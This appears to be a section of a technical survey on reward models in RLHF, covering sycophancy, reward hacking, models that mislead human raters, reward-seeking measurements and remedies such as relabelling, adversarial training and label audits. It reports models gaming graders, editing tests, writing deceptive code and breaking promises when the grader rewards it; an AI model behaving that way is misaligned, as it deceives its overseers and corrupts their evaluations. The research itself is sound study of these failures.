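OpenAI released the update because users reacted well to it in A/B tests, which measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two responses, and how people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up is likely to do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse. The reward and the test therefore shared an error, like the similar judges in an ensemble. The expert testers provided the most independent evidence, and OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to them.

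OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company did not report an experiment separating their effects, so it is not known how much the thumbs reward contributed.

### The goblins

In the other case, ChatGPT developed an obvious fault whose cause was hard to trace. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language.

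Responses using ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of its output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the output. To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words. This percentage shows how widespread the bias was across datasets, but not how much it raised the scores.

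OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Rewarded responses contained the words, the model produced more such responses, and some of these became examples for later models to imitate. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

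OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI does not say how it built the reward, which could have been a reward model trained on people's choices, a critic model or a prompted judge. The preference for creatures may have come from annotators who liked them, if the reward was learned from human labels, or from how a prompted judge scored playful writing. The case is good evidence that a reward can spread a habit beyond its intended setting, but it doesn't show whether human preferences caused the habit.

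Even an accurate judge of individual responses could have this problem. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. A judge that scores one response at a time can't detect that thousands of other responses contain the same joke.

### Raters misled by trained models

A false argument or a hidden programming error is harder to spot than a mention of a goblin. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on a reward modelled on human judgement makes such mistakes more convincing.

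They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and a set of 34 tests on average determined whether the program was correct. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters using PPO and three different rewards:

- a reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages
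- a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena
- for programming, a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests

The programming rule imitated human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the reinforcement learning. Each comparison used 250 questions.

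Raters approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
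| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialised reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance, but not because they had become careless. They used the full three minutes on answers from both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 for the original's).

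The trained models' arguments were more consistent and included invented statistics that raters found persuasive. Their wrong programs were more complicated and often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but was so clearly organised that raters could easily find its error.

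These faults are more dangerous than those in the over-optimised summaries described earlier, which human labellers rated poorly. If people can't see a fault, their approval keeps rising as the fault gets worse, so a graph of human approval doesn't reveal the over-optimisation.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the passage experiments and found serious problems. During reinforcement learning, the program cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could respond only to how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original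 code, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. When they shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered.

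Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the human ratings. They found less severe issues with the programming experiment. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. In an earlier version of the critique, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the programming result.

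That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that common training software shortens texts in this way and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and they still call the result unintended deception. But their raters had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate.

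The passage experiments therefore show what can happen when a judge can't check the facts, but not that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. The programming result is stronger evidence that training can mislead people, though its reward was a fixed rule rather than a learned judge.

### Why better predictions of the labels would not help

The programming experiment shows the limits of fixing a flawed judge by making it predict people's choices more accurately. The simple rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, while the raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the rule already predicted a rater's opinion almost as well as another rater did. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

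Let q be a response's true quality, h the average human rating and s the judge's score, all on the same scale. The judge's error is

s − q = (s − h) + (h − q).

More labels and a larger judge can reduce the first part, s − h, but not the second, h − q, which is the raters' own error.

Suppose 60% of raters would approve a correct program and 75% would approve a wrong one that passes simple tests. A judge that predicts approval perfectly would score the wrong program higher, and reinforcement learning would then make such programs more common. A judge that had not learned this weakness of the raters would do less harm.

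Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of one that imitated human judgement. The share of correct outputs increased, and raters' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less than under the other rewards. For programs, raters' confidence better predicted whether their judgements were right.

Human labels are therefore a safe standard only for qualities that the labellers can check. The conditions of labelling matter as much as the judge. In the Skywork project described earlier, labels improved a reward model most when annotators had to look up facts and run code. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators' feedback from user feedback, which OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training. An annotator can follow instructions to check an answer, while a user who asks for advice may reward the answer they hoped for.

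### A model taught about its judge's biases

A model that has learned its judge's biases could exploit even those that training has never rewarded. In 2025 Anthropic researchers built a model to exploit biases in reward models, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made a similar one from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

The researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. The model then answered ordinary prompts several times each, under instructions that made it exploit the biases to different degrees. A language model counted how many relevant biases each response exploited, and this count served as the reward. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses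 to the two lowest-scoring ones.

The DPO training data excluded any example where one of five held-out biases was relevant or appeared in a response. The model had read about these biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. In tests with 100 prompts per bias, DPO still made the model exploit both the held-out biases and the ones it had trained on more often. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well.

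The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared both when the model exploited several biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that the model had connected the biases rather than learning each one separately. The pattern also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it was not specific to reward models.

This experiment shows that a model can use information about its judge, but not that commercial models do. The researchers deliberately trained the behaviour, and their reward was a count of described biases, not a real reward model's score. However, papers about the biases of real judges are public, so a language model's initial training data may include them.

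### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks for a similar tendency, called reward-seeking, in models that had not been deliberately taught it. A reward-seeking model represents whatever grades its outputs, which can be a reward model, a program or a monitor, and acts on what it believes that grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

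Reward-seeking sometimes shows in a model's written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Such examples don't measure the tendency reliably, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. It may also recognise a statement about the grader as a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to want.

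The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one programming style and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. The documents described what each authority preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

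They trained two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Both preferences must be stated because, in early tests that described only one authority, models often assumed that the others would agree with it. A model might then write comprehensions because it thought that users wanted them too. For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log odds instead of the difference in rates, since a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. In log odds, a change from 90% to 99% is 2.4, while a change from 50% to 59% is 0.4.

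### Checking the measurement

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers think this version had not learned its goal as well as the others, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

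They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

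### Early and late checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed much less, so the later checkpoints probably weren't just better at learning from the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some other sets.

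The researchers then studied honesty instead of programming style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
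|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time, so its good behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

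The grader in these documents is a program that scores code, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so the study doesn't show that RLHF produces the same tendency. It also covers only one training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have developed the tendency, or the documents may not have worked as well on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

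Evidence from other commercial models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same setup.

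*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a lower cheating rate can't show whether reward-seeking has declined, because a reward-seeking model would also stop cheating once it learned that its grader penalises cheating.

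## What keeps a judge in line with human preference during training?

Training a policy changes the responses its judge scores, so a judge that agreed with people at the start may not agree with them later. Developers can retrain the judge on new labels or on responses it scores wrongly, correct its known biases, check answers with a program, or limit how much they optimise the policy against the judge. They can also ask people to label a small sample and use those labels to measure the judge's error. Researchers have tested few of these remedies with human ratings of the resulting policies.

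### New labels on the current policy's responses

A judge's first labels compare responses from models weaker than the policy it will help train, so few of them compare very good responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributed their judges' unreliability at high scores to this shortage. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the comparisons to the old data, trained a new judge and a new policy, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they collected labels on responses from several saved versions of the policy at once.

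They also ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained with a judge that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first judge's comparisons covered only early models' responses. The second's were split evenly between early models, best-of-n choices and policies from previous rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second judge. This is the best evidence for relabelling, because people rated the policies and both judges learned from the same amount of data.

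The judge's task remained hard even with new labels. The final judge matched 74% of labels on early models' responses, 70% on best-of-n choices and 67% on the newest policies' responses. What a judge learns also depends on the question labellers answer. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. The judge could learn from these labels what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

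A judge can go out of date within weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. The table shows how well the paper's reward models predicted annotators' choices in each new batch of labels from late 2024, before and after training on that batch. Annotators either judged responses in finished conversations or chatted with the character themselves.

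| New batch | Finished conversations, before → after | Live chats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% → 72.5% | 51.0% → 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% → 74.2% | 54.6% → 66.9% |

A judge four to six weeks old did little better than chance on live chats. Training on later batches barely improved accuracy on earlier ones, so each batch seems to contain preferences specific to it.

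Noisy test labels can hide the benefit of retraining. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair. When they tested a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair, training raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared ways of running repeated rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from their previous version often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with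 every method tested.

Each round requires new labels, a new judge and another training run. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. In Gao and colleagues' formula, extra rounds reduce the losses from unfamiliar responses but not those from ordinary noise in the judge's scores.

### Training on responses that fool the judge

Developers can look for a judge's mistakes before a policy finds them. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents to discover a reward model's weaknesses and having people review the failures. They warned that this might require more labels than developers could afford.

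Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoid the extra labels by using a second judge. They train an attacking model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target judge scores highly and the second judge scores poorly. With both judges' scores on a common scale, the attacker's reward is

r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ > T, and r₁ − C otherwise.

Here r₁ is the target judge's score, r₂ is the second judge's score, and T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that a response below the threshold earns less than one above it. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from responses that the second judge scores very low.

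The attacks exploited a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B favored text without punctuation. Human evaluators confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks, in that order. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, so a language model that checks the attacks can also be fooled.

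To repair a judge, the researchers pair about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses, mark the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrain the judge from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. According to ratings by other models, not people, policies trained with the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional judge. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that scores began to decline later. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result, in which policies trained with hardened judges drifted less from the starting model and a language model preferred their responses.

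The method takes about three times as much computing as standard RLHF, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks are so alike. It also misses any mistake that both judges make. Disagreement between the judges had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the attacks (−0.70). This suggests that disagreement is more useful for finding bad responses to train on than as a penalty on every response.

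People can find weaknesses by watching a model in use. Nie and colleagues noticed that their model answered Hindi speakers in English and that the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. They collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and gave the policy examples based on its failures. On a difficult test set, wrong-language responses fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### Removing the effects of length and style

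Attacks tend to expose strange failures, but a judge can also have an ordinary bias, such as a preference for long answers. One correction gives length its own term in the Bradley-Terry formula during training:

P(A preferred to B) = σ[r_A − r_B + γ(L_A − L_B)],

where L is a response's length in hundreds of words and γ is a learned weight. The developer then drops the length term and scores responses with r alone.

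Suppose γ is 0.3. Response A has 500 words and an r of 0.5, and response B has 300 words and an r of 0.8. With length included, A leads by 2.0 to 1.7, but removing length puts B ahead by 0.8 to 0.5.

The correction can remove too little of the length effect, because the judge still takes the whole text as input and can learn to reward length through r. Even reward models trained to ignore length gave longer responses higher scores, as an earlier section mentioned. The correction can also remove too much if longer answers are often more complete, because γ then includes some of the credit for completeness.

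Using features such as length can improve a judge's score on a test with fixed labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models measurements of length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's preference data, this raised ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. They did not train a policy on the scores. If the judge had learned to reward length, a policy could have increased its reward just by writing longer responses.

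Developers can also change the training pairs. Bukharin and colleagues tested a method called RRM, which adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a response to an unrelated prompt. Both may be equally long and well formatted, so the judge has to learn to tell whether a response fits the prompt. RRM was among the strongest alternatives to their own method in their tests, though their method kept training stable for longer.

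Nie and colleagues filter out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis. They also compare how often these features appear in preferred and rejected responses, and check the policy's writing after each stage of training. Average length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over the 15 versions. Emoji use still rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. Many other things changed between versions, so these figures don't isolate the filter's effect. The filter takes little compute but discards labels, and the team has to keep adding features to its list. Selection rules such as the length rule in Meta-Rewarding work without retraining the judge, but they also cover only the features someone has thought of.

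### Checking answers with a program

Checking answers with a program avoids a judge's bias toward certain styles. In Gui and colleagues' data, programs that scored highly but failed the tests were about 13% longer than other responses, and were more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation.

A developer can combine a check with a judge so that the judge decides only between answers with the same result:

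reward = c + w × s,

where c is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, s is the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is less than 1. With w = 0.2, a wrong answer earns at most 0.2 and a correct one at least 1, however well written the wrong answer is. In best-of-n sampling, the developer can discard the answers that fail and let the judge choose among the rest.

The check has to be thorough. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests, the policy learned to write incorrect programs that passed them. Good tests take work to write, and most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Simple programs can still catch some faults in conversation. To reduce endless repetition in responses, Nie and colleagues penalised very long responses during reinforcement learning and made other changes. Endless repetition became 57.8% less common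 in use.

### The dispute over KL penalties

Most developers also subtract a penalty from the judge's score when the policy moves away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size. At any given divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which a developer could achieve by stopping training sooner. The penalty also raised the judge's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore trained without it in their other experiments, but they warned that the result might depend on the training settings.

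Aouad and colleagues, whose theory an earlier section described, recommend a limit on divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues asked whether a penalty makes a policy better at a given distance from the starting model, while Aouad and colleagues asked how far the policy should move from that model. A developer could apply both findings by setting a limit on that distance and stopping training there, with no penalty.

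The limit is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. The policies in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used about 4,000 comparisons over four rounds. Even if every response suited every prompt, Aouad and colleagues' formula would give a useful budget of only log(1 + 2 × 4,000), or about 9 nats. But by the fourth round, the policies still had positive gold scores at more than 200 nats. This is consistent with the theory, which describes a policy that uses its whole budget to improve quality, whereas reinforcement learning also changes the wording in ways that don't affect quality. The formula is therefore a better guide for best-of-n than for PPO.

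A limit on divergence also does not rule out rare, very large errors by the judge. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a thousand. This adds about 0.006 nats to the divergence. If the judge overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about one point with almost no penalty. Gui and colleagues cite an analysis of such heavy-tailed errors by Kwa and colleagues (2024), who say in its title that KL regularisation does not mitigate them.

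Nie and colleagues limit the judge's score instead. They test each new version on users for seven days and measure engagement, meaning how many people use the model and how much. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new responses to the previous version's in 70.7% of user conversations, a win rate well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% of internal test conversations. In the user test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a sign of over-optimisation, and aims for about 60%. The next three versions kept to this limit and engagement rose again. Applying the threshold takes no extra effort, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one failure and measures engagement rather than quality.

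### Cautious selection and a cap on n

Soft best-of-n sampling can limit optimisation without changing the policy or the judge. It chooses a response at random but favours high scores. Gui and colleagues' version ranks the responses, gives each a value u from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and chooses a response with probability proportional to exp(λu). If λ is 0, every response is equally likely. With 32 responses and no ties, the top response has a 12% chance when λ is 4 and an 87% chance when λ is 64.

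Inference-time pessimism, a method by Huang and colleagues (2025), weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. This limits how much more probable any response can become, so one extremely high score can't determine which response is chosen. According to Gui and colleagues, the method is designed to keep results from getting worse as more samples are drawn. They could not compare it with their own method because their data lacked the probabilities it needs.

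A simpler option is to cap n. To find the cap, a developer samples a set of responses to each prompt, has people or a program label their quality, and splits the prompts into two halves. On the first half, the developer ranks each prompt's responses by score and averages the quality at each rank. If c_j is the average quality at rank j, counting up from the lowest score, and there are K responses per prompt, the expected quality of best-of-n is

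V(n) = sum over j of c_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the response at rank j is the best-scoring one among n drawn at random.

If K is 4 and the average quality from the lowest rank to the highest is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the judge is useful except at the top rank, where it overrates poor responses.

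| n | Calculation | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 4 | 0.475 |
| 2 | (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 | 0.517 |
| 3 | (1 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4) / 4 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |

The best cap is 2. The developer then measures quality with this cap on the second half of the prompts, because the cap might only suit chance patterns in the first half.

Gui and colleagues applied this to the 65 combinations of task and reward model described earlier. They set a cap only if the top eighth of responses were worse than average on the first half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The gold measure was correctness, not human preference. Compared with always using the best of 32, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68), and soft best-of-n raised it by 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56). Most combinations needed no cap. In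 the six where the top eighth were worse than average, both methods raised accuracy by about 9 points.

The judge's ordinary ranking accuracy identified the combinations that needed a cap almost as well as the quality of the top eighth did. The spread of the scores alone did not help, so a developer needs labels, and the labeled responses have to come from the model in use. On programming problems, Eurus-RM-7B's top-scoring responses were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. Labeling 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts takes about 16,000 labels, which are easy for a program to produce but expensive to collect from people.

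### An audit with 500 human labels

A developer with a smaller budget can use human labels to correct a judge's overall verdict on a new model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many automatic predictions with a few true labels.

Suppose a judge compares a newly trained model with the old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model's response 60% of the time. Taken at face value, the result is very precise, with a 95% interval of 59% to 61%. People then label 500 of the pairs, drawn at random. These are invented results:

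| | People prefer new | People prefer old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Judge prefers old | 50 | 160 | 210 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The judge wrongly favoured the new model 90 times and the old one 50 times. It therefore overstated the new model's win rate by (90 − 50)/500, or 8 points, and the corrected estimate is

0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the correction, count each pair as +1 if the judge wrongly favoured the new model, −1 if it wrongly favoured the old one and 0 if it was right. The variance of these values is 140/500 − 0.08² = 0.274. The standard error is then

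√(0.24/10,000 + 0.274/500) = 0.024,

and the 95% interval is 0.52 ± 1.96 × 0.024, or about 47% to 57%. This slightly overstates the uncertainty because the 500 pairs are among the 10,000. The audit rules out the judge's figure of 60% and leaves open whether people prefer the new model at all.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels, so running the judge on more pairs would hardly help. In this example, the human labels alone give 50% with a margin of error of 4.4 points, compared with 4.7 points when the judge is included. The judge makes the estimate less precise because it agreed with people on only 72% of the pairs, and correcting so many mistakes adds more noise than its 10,000 verdicts remove.

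A later version of the method, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. The judge preferred the new model in 58% of the labelled pairs and 60% of all pairs, so the labelled sample was slightly unfavourable to the new model. With a weight of 0.45, which is about the best value here, the estimate is

0.50 + 0.45 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.509.

The margin falls to 3.9 points, about what 615 human labels would give on their own. If the judge had agreed with people on 90% of the pairs, even the original method would have been as precise as about 1,100 human labels alone. At the accuracy judges usually reach on human votes, the audit is more useful for revealing the judge's bias than for reducing the number of human labels needed.

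The labelled pairs must include responses from the optimised model, because the correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the labelled pairs as on the other 9,500. If the developer instead reuses 500 labels from before training, on which the judge made 60 mistakes in each direction, the correction is zero. The audit result is then 60%, with an interval of about 56% to 64%, which excludes the 52% found on the new model's responses. Training has made the judge's mistakes favour the new model, but the old labels predate that change. For the same reason, each new version of the policy needs its own sample.
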